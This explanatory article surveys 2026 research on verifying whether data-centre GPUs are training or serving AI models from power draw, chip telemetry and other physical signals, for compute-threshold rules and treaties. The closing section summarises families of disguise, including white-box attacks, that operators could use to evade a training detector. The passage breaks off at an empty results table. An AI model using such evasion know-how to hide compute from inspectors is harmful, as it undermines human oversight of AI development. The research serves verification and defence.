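# Telling AI training from inference by power draw and other physical signals

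## What training and inference are, and why outsiders want to tell them apart

An AI model like the one behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to calculate an output from an input. Training means finding good values for the parameters. Inference, also called serving, means running the finished model to answer people's requests. Companies do both on the same hardware, graphics processing units (GPUs, here meaning any chip built for AI computation). Large data centres hold tens of thousands of GPUs.

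A building full of GPUs looks much the same from outside whether it is running training or inference. But the two jobs load the chips differently, and some of the difference can be detected from outside in the site's moment-to-moment power draw, the traffic between its machines, and the heat its cooling has to remove. Researchers had already shown that power draw can reveal what a supercomputer is running, but Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, points out that those studies assumed an operator with nothing to hide. Experiments directly testing the method against an operator with something to hide date only from 2026.

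### What the chips do in each case

A long training run repeats the same step a great many times. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides the step into three phases. In the *forward pass*, the GPU runs a batch of examples through the model and gets an output for each. A language model's output is a prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the GPU compares this prediction with the real text to calculate an error. The *backward pass* works back through the model from that error and calculates a gradient for every parameter, a number for how much, and in which direction, a small change in that parameter would change the error. The *optimizer update* uses the gradients to change the parameters, and the next step starts from the slightly changed model.

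Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, put the arithmetic in the backward pass at about twice that of the forward pass, so training a model on a page of text takes roughly three times the computation of only processing it. They argue that an operator can move the energy use around, or do less training, but cannot drop the extra work and still have a model that learns. That seems right for equal amounts of text. But outsiders don't know how much text is being processed, so they can't identify training from a high power reading alone.

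No single GPU could train a large model in a useful time, so operators spread the work over many. In the simplest arrangement, every GPU holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. After the backward pass, each GPU has gradients from its share only, and the GPUs must pool them over the network before the update to stop the copies drifting apart. Other arrangements split the model itself across GPUs and also need exchanges during the forward and backward passes. In *synchronous training*, all GPUs finish a step and exchange results before they start the next. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) explains that every step waits for the slowest GPU, and that the GPUs alternate between computing and exchanging about once a second. The number of steps completed each second is the run's *cadence*, which appears in the power draw as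 a repeating rise and fall.

Serving needs only the forward pass, with no gradients or parameter updates. A language model handles each request in two phases. In *prefill* the GPU reads the whole prompt in a brief burst of heavy computation. In *decode* it produces the answer one token at a time, with another forward pass for each token. Serving systems handle many requests together, and current ones use continuous batching, which adds new requests and drops finished ones at every decode step. So serving has steps too, but the make-up of the batch keeps changing. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that serving has no regular rhythm that a meter could track. They inferred this from how serving software schedules its work and built it into a simulation, but did not measure it at a real site.

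### Rules that treat the two differently

Several proposals for governing AI single out training for regulation and measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is a single addition or multiplication, and a modern GPU does about a quadrillion of them a second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that the total used in training roughly tracks how capable the model will be, and that a developer can estimate it before the run begins, whereas tests of ability have to wait until the model exists.

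*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that uses such thresholds as limits. States would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could still use existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen NVIDIA H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in two years. They say that the political will for the treaty does not exist.

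Regulators can also use the threshold to decide who has to register. According to Erben and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold, and it has further duties on evaluation, incident reports and cybersecurity. Erben and colleagues think the count should exclude the computing used to run the finished model for its users. The United States also required reports of training runs above 10^26 FLOP under Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, until President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

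Rules like these separate training from inference by whether the parameters change. The treaty draft uses almost the same wording when it counts post-training, which is further training of a model that already works, as a method of creating frontier models and excludes prompting. Scher and colleagues leave inference free partly because controls on it would have to be more invasive, and partly because they are betting that today's models are tolerable. They concede that the bet can go wrong. Once somebody has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm just by running, a rule about training comes too late and inference needs controls as well. But as long as a rule restricts training and leaves inference free, someone has to establish which of the two a given set of chips is doing, and Scher and colleagues make that the first task of chip monitoring.

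*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international agreements, four of which include checks made from outside the chip. It classifies these checks as a way to keep monitored sites within the rules. A sensor on a known cable does not help with the separate problem of finding undeclared sites.

### Why the operator's word is not enough

The *operator* runs the chips and may want to hide what they are doing. The *verifier* is an outside party, such as an inspectorate or a rival government, that wants to know what the chips are doing without trusting the operator. Governments now depend heavily on the operator's word. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) observed that oversight of frontier AI often relies on companies' self-reporting, and that companies have growing incentives to obscure the results.

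Erben and colleagues distinguish two ways such reporting fails. The developer may understate a run or not report it at all. A regulator can check for understatement by comparing two estimates of the run's compute, one based on the hardware and the hours of use, the other on the size of the model and its data. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and a developer who forges all the inputs consistently will pass. The comparison can't detect an undeclared run, because there is no report to check.

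Monitoring the machines with software does not solve this problem if the operator controls the software. GPUs have built-in sensors, but Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator could fake the readings, or replay those from a permitted job while running a forbidden one. Rahman and Tajdari, whose detector depends on these sensors, accept this. Where the adversary owns the hardware, they assume that the chips have some protection against tampering, which is a large assumption. A customer who rents GPUs from a cloud company is easier to monitor, because the company controls the machines.

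The current in a power cable is harder to fake, because an operator can change it only by changing what the equipment does. Kimpson and colleagues argue that every such distortion of a training run slows the run, makes learning less efficient, or both, so the useful question is how much speed and efficiency an operator must give up to hide it. This is the main case for physical measurement, but the verifier has to get a sensor into the building and protect it from interference. Gargiulo and Kulp expect this would require its own regulation and probably a continuous presence on site. A physical trace is also indirect evidence. Kimpson and colleagues' method detects a periodic schedule rather than training itself, and other loads with a similar rhythm also trigger it.

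### Where a sensor can go

Readings from inside the chip, called *chip telemetry*, cover the widest range. Rahman and Tajdari collect nine of them once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speeds. Gargiulo and Kulp instead measured the current in the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 GPU ten million times a second. They used a *current probe*, a loop that senses the magnetic field around a cable without cutting it. The probe measures only one quantity, but it does so far more often and doesn't rely on the operator's software.

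A *site meter* sits further out, on the feed to a rack, a hall or a whole data centre. It takes about ten readings a second, a million times fewer than the probe, and measures a training run's power together with that of everything else on the feed. Kimpson and colleagues doubt that a realistic agreement will often let inspectors measure any closer. They tested their method at this level on simulated power, not on recordings from a real facility.

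Sensors can also go on the network, which has to carry the gradients exchanged during training, and in the cooling system, where the energy the chips use leaves as heat. People disagree about how far a verifier could rely on the network. Scher and colleagues list network measurements with power and heat as off-chip monitoring, while Kimpson and colleagues list network taps among the channels that require the verifier to trust hardware the operator controls. Scher and colleagues think readings of power, heat and traffic at the perimeter would give some clues, but reasonable assurance would probably also require some mix of cameras, inspectors and mechanisms inside the chips.

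### How to score a detector

A detector classifies a stretch of recording, called a *window*, by whether the chips were training during it. Windows in the 2026 studies run from five seconds to five minutes. A short window may catch only part of a training step, so studies need a rule for which windows count as training. Kimpson counts a window as training if it holds at least one complete optimizer update, and leaves windows with only part of a step out of the detection figures.

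Two rates describe how well the detector works. The *detection rate* is the share of training windows that it flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of windows without training that it flags anyway. In a test that pooled nine types of GPU, Rahman and Tajdari report a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. At that false-alarm rate, a single GPU that only serves customers would send the verifier about 88 false alarms a day, because a day holds 2,880 thirty-second windows.

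The same arithmetic makes accuracy, the share of all windows that a detector sorts correctly, a poor guide on its own. Accuracy depends on how much training data the researchers included in the test, and a real site may do very little training.

A verifier can reduce missed training by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. A detector typically scores each window, and the verifier sets the threshold above which it flags a window. A lower threshold catches more training but also flags more innocent work. The verifier can also wait for repeated flags. Kimpson's monitor starts an alarm only when the detector has flagged three of five consecutive windows. The error rate for single windows therefore differs from the rate for whole runs, and 1% can be good or bad depending on which it describes.

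A good score can also mislead if the detector has learned only to recognize the examples it was built with. A *held-out test* checks for this by trying the detector on a model, chip or disguise that wasn't used to build it. Rahman and Tajdari's hardest disguises came from an attacker who could inspect the detector's workings. A detector built with examples of the same disguise caught it every time, while one built only with examples of other disguises caught it between 43% and 87% of the time. The result also depends on what the researchers hold out. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector had more trouble with an unfamiliar disguise than with an unfamiliar model, and because they made all their recordings on one GPU, their results give no evidence about other chips.

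## How training and inference draw power

A GPU draws the most power when its arithmetic units are busy and far less when they wait for data. An NVIDIA H100 is rated at 700 watts, which limits its average draw over about a second. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chip drew about 72 watts at rest. During both training and inference, power rises and falls between these two values. The two workloads often reach the same power levels, so a verifier has to go by the timing of the changes.

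### One training step as a power curve

In a large synchronous run, the arithmetic units are busy almost constantly during the forward and backward passes, and each chip draws close to its rated power. The GPUs then exchange gradients, which leaves those units with little to do, and power falls, sometimes almost to the idle level. The optimizer update follows, and power rises again with the next forward pass. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025) reports this pattern on racks of H100s during a large training job. The paper comes from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, and such companies rarely publish these recordings.

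Choukse and colleagues point out that power drops because the GPUs have finished computing, whether or not they have begun exchanging gradients. Training software can send some gradients while the GPU is still computing others, which fills in part of the dip. Most large jobs still have a stretch at the end of each step when the GPUs have nothing left to compute.

The optimizer update is hard to pick out in published power curves. The model that most later work relies on has only two levels, a high one for computing and a low one for exchange, with none for the update. In some set-ups, power is low during the update. Vercellino and colleagues ran software that kept the optimizer's working data in the server's main memory to save space on the GPU. Data had to travel between the two at each step, and the GPUs drew less power while it did.

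Slower, less regular dips interrupt this fast rhythm. At regular intervals, operators save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's parameters and sometimes of the optimizer's data, so that a run can resume after a crash. The GPUs have little to do while the copy goes to storage. Failures cause further gaps. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the electrical side of AI data centres, reports that an exchange or a checkpoint can take a whole facility from nearly full power towards an idle floor of 20% to 25% within seconds, and that the power recovers just as fast.

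### Ko and Zhu's model of the curve

Ko and Zhu (2025) quantify this curve in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, which studies whether large data centres could set off oscillations in the power grid. They built their model from published measurements of smaller systems because nobody had published any from the newest sites. Kimpson and colleagues later used the model for their simulated site meter.

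In the model, every training step has a computing phase with high power and an exchange phase with lower power. The step lasts

T = 1 / (f₀ × (1 + ξ))

seconds, where f₀ is the run's cadence and ξ is a random number that changes with every step and has a standard deviation of 0.1. So the steps of a run with a cadence of one a second mostly take between 0.9 and 1.1 seconds. The computing phase takes up a share r of the step, and the power then sits near a peak level P. In the exchange phase it sits near P × (1 − d), where d is the average depth of the dip. Both levels also carry some random scatter. Ko and Zhu give separate values for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller dataset and fewer GPUs.

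| Quantity | Training | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence f₀, in steps a second | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Share r of each step spent computing | 55% to 80% | 70% to 90% |
| Average dip d outside the computing phase | 30% | 80% |
| Scatter of the power level between steps (standard deviation) | 5% | 3% |

With values from the middle of the training ranges, a 700-watt GPU draws 700 watts for about two thirds of a second and then 490 watts for the remaining third. Its average draw is P × (1 − (1 − r) × d), or about 630 watts, 90% of the peak. A meter that reports one average a minute would show a steady load of about 630 watts instead of the cycle.

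The evidence for these numbers varies in quality. The cadence comes from grid monitoring reports that linked AI data centres to oscillations of about one cycle a second, and the range for the computing phase comes from studies that profiled GPUs at work. The random variation in step length has a weaker basis, because Ko and Zhu took it from a measured spread in GPU utilization, which is a different quantity. They could not check the finished curve against measurements from a large site, since companies keep those private. They report that its general shape resembles public traces, and that researchers at Amazon's cloud business and at Meta found it highly consistent with their own experience. This supports the two-level shape reasonably well, but it doesn't show how deep or how frequent the dips are.

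Choukse and colleagues describe deeper dips, with power close to idle in the exchange phase. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) found that a server with eight H100s drew a median of 7.92 kilowatts while training a language model and 1.86 kilowatts when idle. A fall to idle on that server would be a dip of about 77%, more than twice Ko and Zhu's average for training. Choukse's and Ko and Zhu's figures probably differ because jobs overlap the exchange with computing to different degrees, and because Ko and Zhu use an average while Choukse and colleagues describe how low the power can go. A simulation with 30% dips therefore gives the verifier a weaker signal than some real runs would.

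The power dips in training can come much faster or slower than once a second. Choukse and colleagues report dips from once a second or faster to once every tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. In the run they recorded, most of the fluctuation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second. Mughees and colleagues mention exchange cycles as short as 25 to 50 milliseconds, or 20 to 40 a second, far outside Ko and Zhu's range. According to Kimpson and colleagues, the cadence depends on the size of the model and the batch, how the operator splits the work, the network and the hardware. It can also drift within a run, because an overheating GPU or a congested network link can slow every other GPU for minutes or hours. Kimpson and colleagues therefore added a slow drift to Ko and Zhu's model, which has only random variation from step to step.

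Ko and Zhu also describe a late stage of fine-tuning in which power stays high and hardly fluctuates, and they attribute this to lower learning rates. That explanation is doubtful, because the learning rate changes the size of each parameter update but not the amount of arithmetic. Their model covers only the early stage of fine-tuning. If the flat late stage is common, some training has no visible rhythm in its power draw even when the operator isn't hiding anything.

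### Measured training runs

Vercellino and colleagues at the National Laboratory of the Rockies published some of the most detailed open recordings of power draw. The lab's supercomputer has servers with four H100s each. The team read the power of the GPUs and CPUs ten times a second from the chips' own sensors, which have an error of about 5% on NVIDIA's GPUs.

In one job, Vercellino and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters, on 2 to 16 servers. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The servers spent about three minutes loading the model and data, and then their power draw fluctuated rapidly, with quieter gaps in between. The researchers found the fluctuations consistent with GPUs alternating between computing and exchanging results,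 and the pattern became more pronounced as they added servers. So even light fine-tuning shows this pattern, at least when it runs on several servers.

Vercellino and colleagues' other training job, for the image generator Stable Diffusion, had much larger power swings. Total power across 16 servers moved between about 12 and 48 kilowatts. They trace most of this to the evaluation phases, when the job stopped learning and generated images to test the model's quality. Generating images is inference, which is a reason not to treat large swings as proof of training.

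In older measurements, Latif and colleagues read the power only once a minute, so their eight-hour language-model run shows the level of power draw but not the rhythm of the training steps. The server drew a median of 7.92 kilowatts, well below the manufacturer's maximum of 10.2, and even a stress test of every GPU and processor reached only 8.48. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) combines these measurements with results from a commercial cloud and finds the same shortfall across other training jobs. Power draw also depends on the type of job and its settings. When Latif and colleagues trained an image classifier with small batches, the server drew a median of 4.68 kilowatts, and with batches eight times larger it drew 6.26. A verifier who expected training to run near full power would have missed both of these runs.

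The logs that operators already keep have a similar problem. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a site with about 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 chips. The power supplies in each rack take a running average over one second, and the monitoring system stores a reading every few seconds. If a run completes one step a second, each average covers exactly one cycle of high and low power, so the readings are all the same and the log doesn't show the cycle. The site's engineers had to connect an oscilloscope, which records fast electrical changes, to see a rack's power in detail.

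### How serving draws power

Power draw varies differently in inference than in training because the GPU has a different bottleneck in each phase. In prefill, it can process the whole prompt in parallel, so it is limited by how fast it can do arithmetic. In decode, its arithmetic units are idle much of the time while it fetches data from memory. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) gives 80% to 90% of rated power for prefill and 40% to 60% for decode.

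When a GPU serves few users, each request is visible in its power draw. Wilkins and colleagues recorded an H100 serving a small version of Llama, with one request arriving every four seconds on average. Power jumped when a request arrived, stayed roughly level while the GPU wrote the answer, and fell when the answer was complete. The time to process the prompt (prefill) grows faster than the prompt's length, and the time to write the answer (decode) is the number of tokens in the answer multiplied by the time per token.

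A busy server rarely shows these phases separately. Under continuous batching, one user's prefill overlaps with other users' decode, so the power draw reflects the mix at that moment. Wilkins and colleagues found that two quantities account for most of the power draw: the number of active requests, and whether that number has just risen, which usually means a new prompt is in prefill. They sorted the measured power into 8 to 12 typical levels for each combination of chip, model and set-up, then trained a small neural network to predict the sequence of levels from the two quantities. In tests on seven language models and two generations of GPU, the median error in total energy was under 5% for most combinations. A simpler method with one fixed power level for each phase produced artificial jumps and missed the levels in between.

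If the number of active requests drives the power, then the timing of the changes depends on users, who don't send prompts at regular intervals. The smaller variations aren't regular either. Wilkins and colleagues found that, for ordinary models, the power within a level varied almost independently from one moment to the next. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, the variations last longer because the work depends on the text, so the power drifts slowly with no fixed cycle. Wilkins and colleagues were not looking for regular cycles, though, and they produce their traces at four readings a second, which cannot show anything faster than two cycles a second. That limit still covers Ko and Zhu's range for training.

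Vercellino and colleagues measured a server running Llama-3 70B in three-minute runs, each with a steady stream of requests. Power rose with the request rate and levelled off near 2.8 kilowatts at about 25 prompts a second. The recordings also contain sudden drops, which they do not explain, so a detector has to account for drops that are unrelated to gradients. Mughees and colleagues compared GPU power recordings from training and inference, and describe repeated reductions during training and irregular bursts during inference.

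Because Ko and Zhu left serving out, Kimpson and colleagues built their own power curve for it. In it, average power is half of the peak. Decode adds random fluctuation spread between 0.1 and 4 cycles a second, with a standard deviation of 40% of the peak, and short prefill bursts arrive at random about every twelve seconds. They chose these sizes themselves and deliberately made serving noisy to give their detector a hard test. Over the range of cadences they search, simulated serving fluctuates more than simulated training, but without a peak at any one frequency. Real decode power may well be steadier. The power controller in *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) relies on decode power staying flat, because memory speed limits the GPU.

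That controller is for servers that run prefill on some GPUs and decode on others. The claim that serving has no rhythm is weakest for this arrangement. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a pool of GPUs doing only prefill under constant demand may repeat the same work at regular intervals. Bulk jobs that run a fixed set of documents through a model can do the same. The lack of rhythm comes from irregular requests and a constantly changing batch, and an operator can have honest reasons to run jobs that have neither.

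### Why the level of power is not enough

Training and inference draw overlapping amounts of power when measured on the same servers with the same instruments. The Stable Diffusion training job on 16 servers ranged from about 0.75 to 3 kilowatts per server. A single server answering a steady stream of requests drew about 2.8 kilowatts, close to the top of that range.

A whole site that draws a large share of its rated power isn't necessarily training. Vercellino and colleagues used their recordings to simulate a year at a 10-megawatt site that ran only training and fine-tuning, and a year at a 1-megawatt site that only served users. The training site never drew more than about 73% of its rated power, while the serving site reached 80%. These results depend on the jobs they chose, and a site built around one enormous training run would look different.

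Measurements from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which Patel and colleagues published in 2023 and 2024, had already pointed to whether servers reach peak power at the same time as a better clue. Patel and colleagues were studying how many more servers a data centre could run on the same power supply. According to Vercellino and colleagues' summary, training left about 3% of the power capacity spare and serving left about 21%, even though single servers also reached high peaks when serving. The training servers peaked together, so the group needed almost the sum of their individual peaks, whereas the serving servers peaked at different times and needed less power at once. *LLM Inference Serving* (2024), a survey of serving methods, also credits the Azure work with showing that serving gives operators more room to manage power.

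### Ten thousand GPUs in step

The difference between peaking together and peaking separately grows with the size of the site. Suppose that 10,000 GPUs of 700 watts each dip by 30% in the exchange phase. Each dip is 210 watts. If all the GPUs belong to one synchronous run, the dips coincide and simply add up:

10,000 × 210 watts = 2.1 megawatts.

The whole site draws 7 megawatts at its peak, and its power drops by 30% about once a second, just as each GPU's does.

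Now suppose that each GPU dips by the same amount and as often, but at moments unrelated to the others. At any instant some are high and some are low, and most of the changes cancel. They don't cancel completely, because chance sometimes puts a few more GPUs in the low phase than usual. For independent fluctuations the variances add up, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The total therefore fluctuates √N times as much as one GPU, where N is the number of GPUs. With 10,000 GPUs, √N is 100:

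100 × 210 watts = 21 kilowatts.

That is 0.3% of the site's power, a hundredth of the synchronous run's swing. The square-root rule strictly applies to the standard deviation, not to the full height of the dip. With the middle values of Ko and Zhu's ranges, the standard deviation is about 98 watts for one GPU, 0.98 megawatts for the synchronous site and 9.8 kilowatts for the independent one. The ratio is still a hundred, and it grows with the number of GPUs. At 100,000 GPUs, the synchronous swing would be 21 megawatts, more than three hundred times the independent one and in line with the tens of megawatts that Choukse and colleagues report for extreme cases.

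Many sites fall between these extremes because they run several training jobs at once. If ten runs share the 10,000 GPUs equally, each swings by 210 kilowatts, and ten independent swings combine to about 660 kilowatts. The exact figure depends on timing, since two jobs with the same cadence reinforce each other if their dips coincide and partly cancel if one computes while the other exchanges data. The scheduling method in *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) protects the grid by delaying the start of some jobs by a few seconds so that their dips fall at different times. Such delays do little to hide a site with one dominant run, because no other job there is large enough to offset its swings.

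Some measurements support the idea that swings add in full within a job. In the recordings by Vercellino and colleagues, the standard deviation of the power grew in direct proportion to the number of servers, for both the language model and the image generator. If the servers had varied independently, it would have grown with the square root of that number. The recordings cover at most 16 servers, and the standard deviation is taken over the whole session, so it includes shared slow changes such as start-up and evaluation as well as the steps. Choukse and colleagues say that the same proportional growth holds in far larger jobs. The engineers of the 100-megawatt site also saw substantial swings across the whole data centre when a single job occupied most of its GPUs. They found that the peaks of different GPUs and racks are milliseconds apart, which is enough to blur very short spikes but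 hardly affects a rhythm of about a second.

Kimpson and colleagues note that when separate copies of a model each answer their own users, their combined power fluctuations should grow only as the square root of the number of copies. Their simulation treats all the serving at a site as one copy, which probably makes serving look noisier than it would be at a large real site. Serving GPUs aren't fully independent, since demand rises and falls for all of them between day and night, but that change takes hours and can't imitate a rhythm of about a second.

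### Why one card shows so little

When a single GPU trains a model, its power draw barely varies with the training steps. Kimpson and colleagues measured this on an NVIDIA A100, an older chip than the H100, with its built-in power sensor. The card drew about 370 watts throughout, and the steps changed that by only a few watts, around 0.4% of the board's power. For a large run, Ko and Zhu report an average dip of 30%.

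A single card's power barely changes during training because it has no other GPUs to exchange gradients with. It goes from the forward pass to the backward pass to the update and into the next step without waiting, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. The deep dip in power occurs when many GPUs stop to synchronize. Kimpson and colleagues therefore think that Ko and Zhu's model is a better guide to what a site meter would record than measurements on their own card, which they used mainly to estimate how much various disguises would slow a run.

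The rhythm is weak because the job runs on a single GPU, not because the sensor measures only one. The same sensor on one GPU of a thousand-GPU run would record the full dip, because that GPU has to stop to exchange data with the others. To detect training on a single GPU, a detector has to use a signal other than the dip. Laboratory tests on one GPU also lack the dip, which is the most visible sign of a large training run.

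## Classifying jobs from the chip's own sensors

A single GPU's power draw barely changes with the steps of training, but the GPU also takes other measurements of itself. A detector that combines all of these readings has more information than one that uses power alone, and the verifier needs no extra equipment to collect them.

Researchers classified jobs from monitoring data well before anyone tested the method on people trying to hide their jobs. In 2022, Tang and colleagues published the MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge, which invited others to identify the jobs on a university's computing cluster from its monitoring records. Rahman and Tajdari cite it, along with a 2025 paper by Weakley and colleagues, as evidence that a classifier can separate machine learning from other computing when nobody disguises their jobs. Other groups used power alone. Maia and colleagues (2022)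 inferred the structure of neural networks from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable, and Arefin and Serwadda (2025) inferred a GPU's activity from power measurements at a computer's USB and HDMI ports.

Gangwal and colleagues came closer to the verifier's problem in 2019 by building classifiers to detect secret cryptocurrency mining. They predicted that miners might evade detection by mining less, which would reduce their profit. Rahman and Tajdari expected hidden training to involve the same trade-off. Their study, published in June 2026, tested a training detector against a long series of disguises.

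### How the classifier works

Rahman and Tajdari recorded GPU sensor readings while running jobs of known type. They ran roughly 150 different jobs (their own counts range from 149 to 162) 1,404 times on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, a data-centre chip. Training made up 867 of the runs and inference 352. The other 185 were either unrelated work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering, or recordings of an idle GPU. The researchers disguised 421 of the training runs, nearly half, as something else.

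NVIDIA's management software supplied nine readings once a second: power, temperature, memory use, two clock speeds, how busy the processor and its memory were, and how much data flowed in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the server. Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 reports all nine, and collecting them does not measurably slow the job.

The main results use 30-second windows. The software calculates 166 numbers, called features, from each window. Of these, 117 are simple statistics, such as the average, the spread and the highest value, with thirteen for each of the nine signals. Another fifteen measure autocorrelation, which is how closely a signal resembles itself a set number of seconds earlier. For example, a signal that repeats every ten seconds has a high autocorrelation at ten seconds. The remaining features combine several signals or measure patterns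 typical of one kind of job, such as how long memory use takes to level off or how long the GPU is idle.

One reading a second is too slow to follow the steps of a large training run, because it can't track a cycle shorter than two seconds and most training steps in Ko and Zhu's model are shorter than that. So the classifier has to rely on slower patterns and on how the signals relate to each other.

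The classifier is a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the features, such as whether the spread in power exceeds a certain value. The training procedure builds each tree from a different random sample of the examples, and the forest averages their answers into a probability that the window contains training. Among the other methods Rahman and Tajdari tried, a different way of combining trees did almost as well, while logistic regression, which can only add up weighted features, reached 89.8% accuracy against the forest's 98.2%. This suggests that the evidence for training lies largely in combinations of features.

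The version Rahman and Tajdari propose for actual use has two forests. The first uses all the features to decide whether a job is machine learning. The second sorts machine-learning jobs into training and inference, without any feature for the absolute level of power, memory use or clock speed. They removed these levels so that the second forest would not memorize particular chips and models, and so that an operator could not fool it by imitating the consumption of a chip built for inference.

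That design is hard to reconcile with their explanation of why detection works. They argue that an operator can't hide training's extra energy use, and they credit a cumulative-energy feature with helping to catch the best-disguised training jobs. But they describe the forest that separates training from inference as using only the shape and rhythm of the signals. Its success is therefore weak evidence for the energy argument, though the argument may still be right.

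### What the 98.2% measures

The detection rate of 98.9% and the false-alarm rate of 3.06% come from the study's main test, in which the classifier sorted 98.2% of windows correctly. Window length had little effect on accuracy, which was 98.15% with five-second windows and between 98.2% and 99.0% with windows of 15 seconds or more.

The researchers used five-fold cross-validation. They divided the runs into five groups, trained the classifier on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been tested. They kept all windows from each run in the same group. Otherwise the score would mean little, because each window overlaps the next by half, and a classifier could do well by recognizing runs it had already seen.

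But the rule allows runs of the same job to appear in both the classifier's examples and its test set. Each job has about nine runs on average, often on different GPUs, so most test runs, including disguised ones, had closely related runs among the examples. The 98.2% therefore measures how well the classifier recognizes new runs of familiar jobs, including jobs with familiar disguises. Rahman and Tajdari report accuracy on unseen disguises separately. The 98.2% also doesn't measure accuracy for honest operators alone, since disguised runs make up 30% of the data. When they held out entire jobs, using only undisguised ones, average accuracy was 97.6%.

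The classifier's accuracy figures also depend on the mix of jobs. Because 62% of the runs were training, a detector that labeled every run as training would have been right 62% of the time. Of the windows the classifier flagged, 97.4% were training, but at a site where only one window in a hundred contained training, the same error rates would make about three in four flags wrong.

Rahman and Tajdari also report that the classifier is 100% accurate on new, undisguised jobs once it has data from all nine GPUs. This seems to contradict the false-alarm rate, since 3.06% of the windows from runs without training set off the detector, and none of those runs were disguised. The accuracy was probably measured over whole runs and the false-alarm rate over single windows.

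A bigger problem for a verifier is that the researchers list serving many users at once, as commercial services do, among the gaps in their data. Their 264 inference runs covered language models from the small TinyLlama to DeepSeek's very large V3 and R1. On a busy server, though, overlapping requests produce different signals from a single stream. The 3.06% might be higher or lower there, and the study doesn't show which.

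They tested the classifier on unfamiliar hardware by building it on eight GPU models and trying it on the ninth, leaving out each model in turn. Accuracy was 100% on every model except the B200, for which the paper gives 99.4% in one place and 99.8% in another. Classifiers built on only one GPU model did much worse. Those built on one data-centre chip stayed above 90% accuracy on another, but those built on a consumer card often got less than half of the windows right on a data-centre chip. A verifier would therefore need recordings from a range of chips.

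The classifier scored higher on a GPU model it had not been trained on than in the main test, probably because its training data included the same jobs running on the other eight GPUs. The study does not test a new AI model on a new chip, a combination that a verifier will eventually meet. All nine GPUs are NVIDIA products released since 2020. Rahman and Tajdari did not test chips from AMD or Huawei, or those that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres.

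### Why a snapshot is not enough

A simpler detector could look at what kind of work the chip is doing at one moment. Training does a lot of arithmetic for every byte of data it fetches from memory. This ratio is called *arithmetic intensity*, and engineers use it in the roofline model, which gives the highest speed a job can reach on a chip:

speed = min(P, I × B)

Here P is the chip's peak rate of arithmetic, B is the rate at which it can fetch data from memory, and I is the arithmetic intensity, the number of operations the job does per byte fetched. Suppose a chip can do 60 trillion operations a second and fetch 3 trillion bytes a second. A job with 5 operations per byte can reach only 15 trillion operations a second, a quarter of the peak, because memory can't supply data fast enough. At 20 or more operations per byte, memory no longer limits the job's speed.

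Arithmetic intensity helps separate training from decode, because decode is limited by memory and training mostly isn't, but it doesn't reliably separate training from other workloads. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 set-ups on an H100, none of which trained a model, and 101 of them (35%) fell inside the range typical of training. Decode stayed limited by memory, but language-model prefill matched training almost exactly, since reading a prompt takes the same kind of forward pass that begins a training step. Some image classifiers entered the range when they processed larger batches, and image models built on the transformer design, which language models also use, entered it with a single image.

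The 35% rules out arithmetic intensity as a test on its own. It is not a false-alarm rate for a real site, though, since it depends on which set-ups the researchers chose, and 115 of the 286 were prefill. The problem would be worst at sites that run prefill and decode on separate GPUs, because the prefill GPUs would look like they were training all day. To tell prefill from training, a detector has to follow how the signals change over time.

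### Five rounds of disguise

Rahman and Tajdari then acted as both attacker and defender. In each of five rounds, they invented new ways to disguise training, tried them on the current classifier, and rebuilt the classifier with the new examples. They ended up with 20 families of disguise. Some change how busy the GPU looks, while others use less memory, imitate a different kind of work, mix the training into inference, or spread it over several GPUs. In the last round, the attacker could study the classifier itself (a *white-box* attack).

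The classifier caught a disguise every time once it had examples of it. The table below shows how often it caught disguises it had no examples of.

| Round | Class of disguise | Detection by a classifier that had seen no disguises | Detection by a classifier that had seen other disguises, but not this one |
|---|---|---|---|
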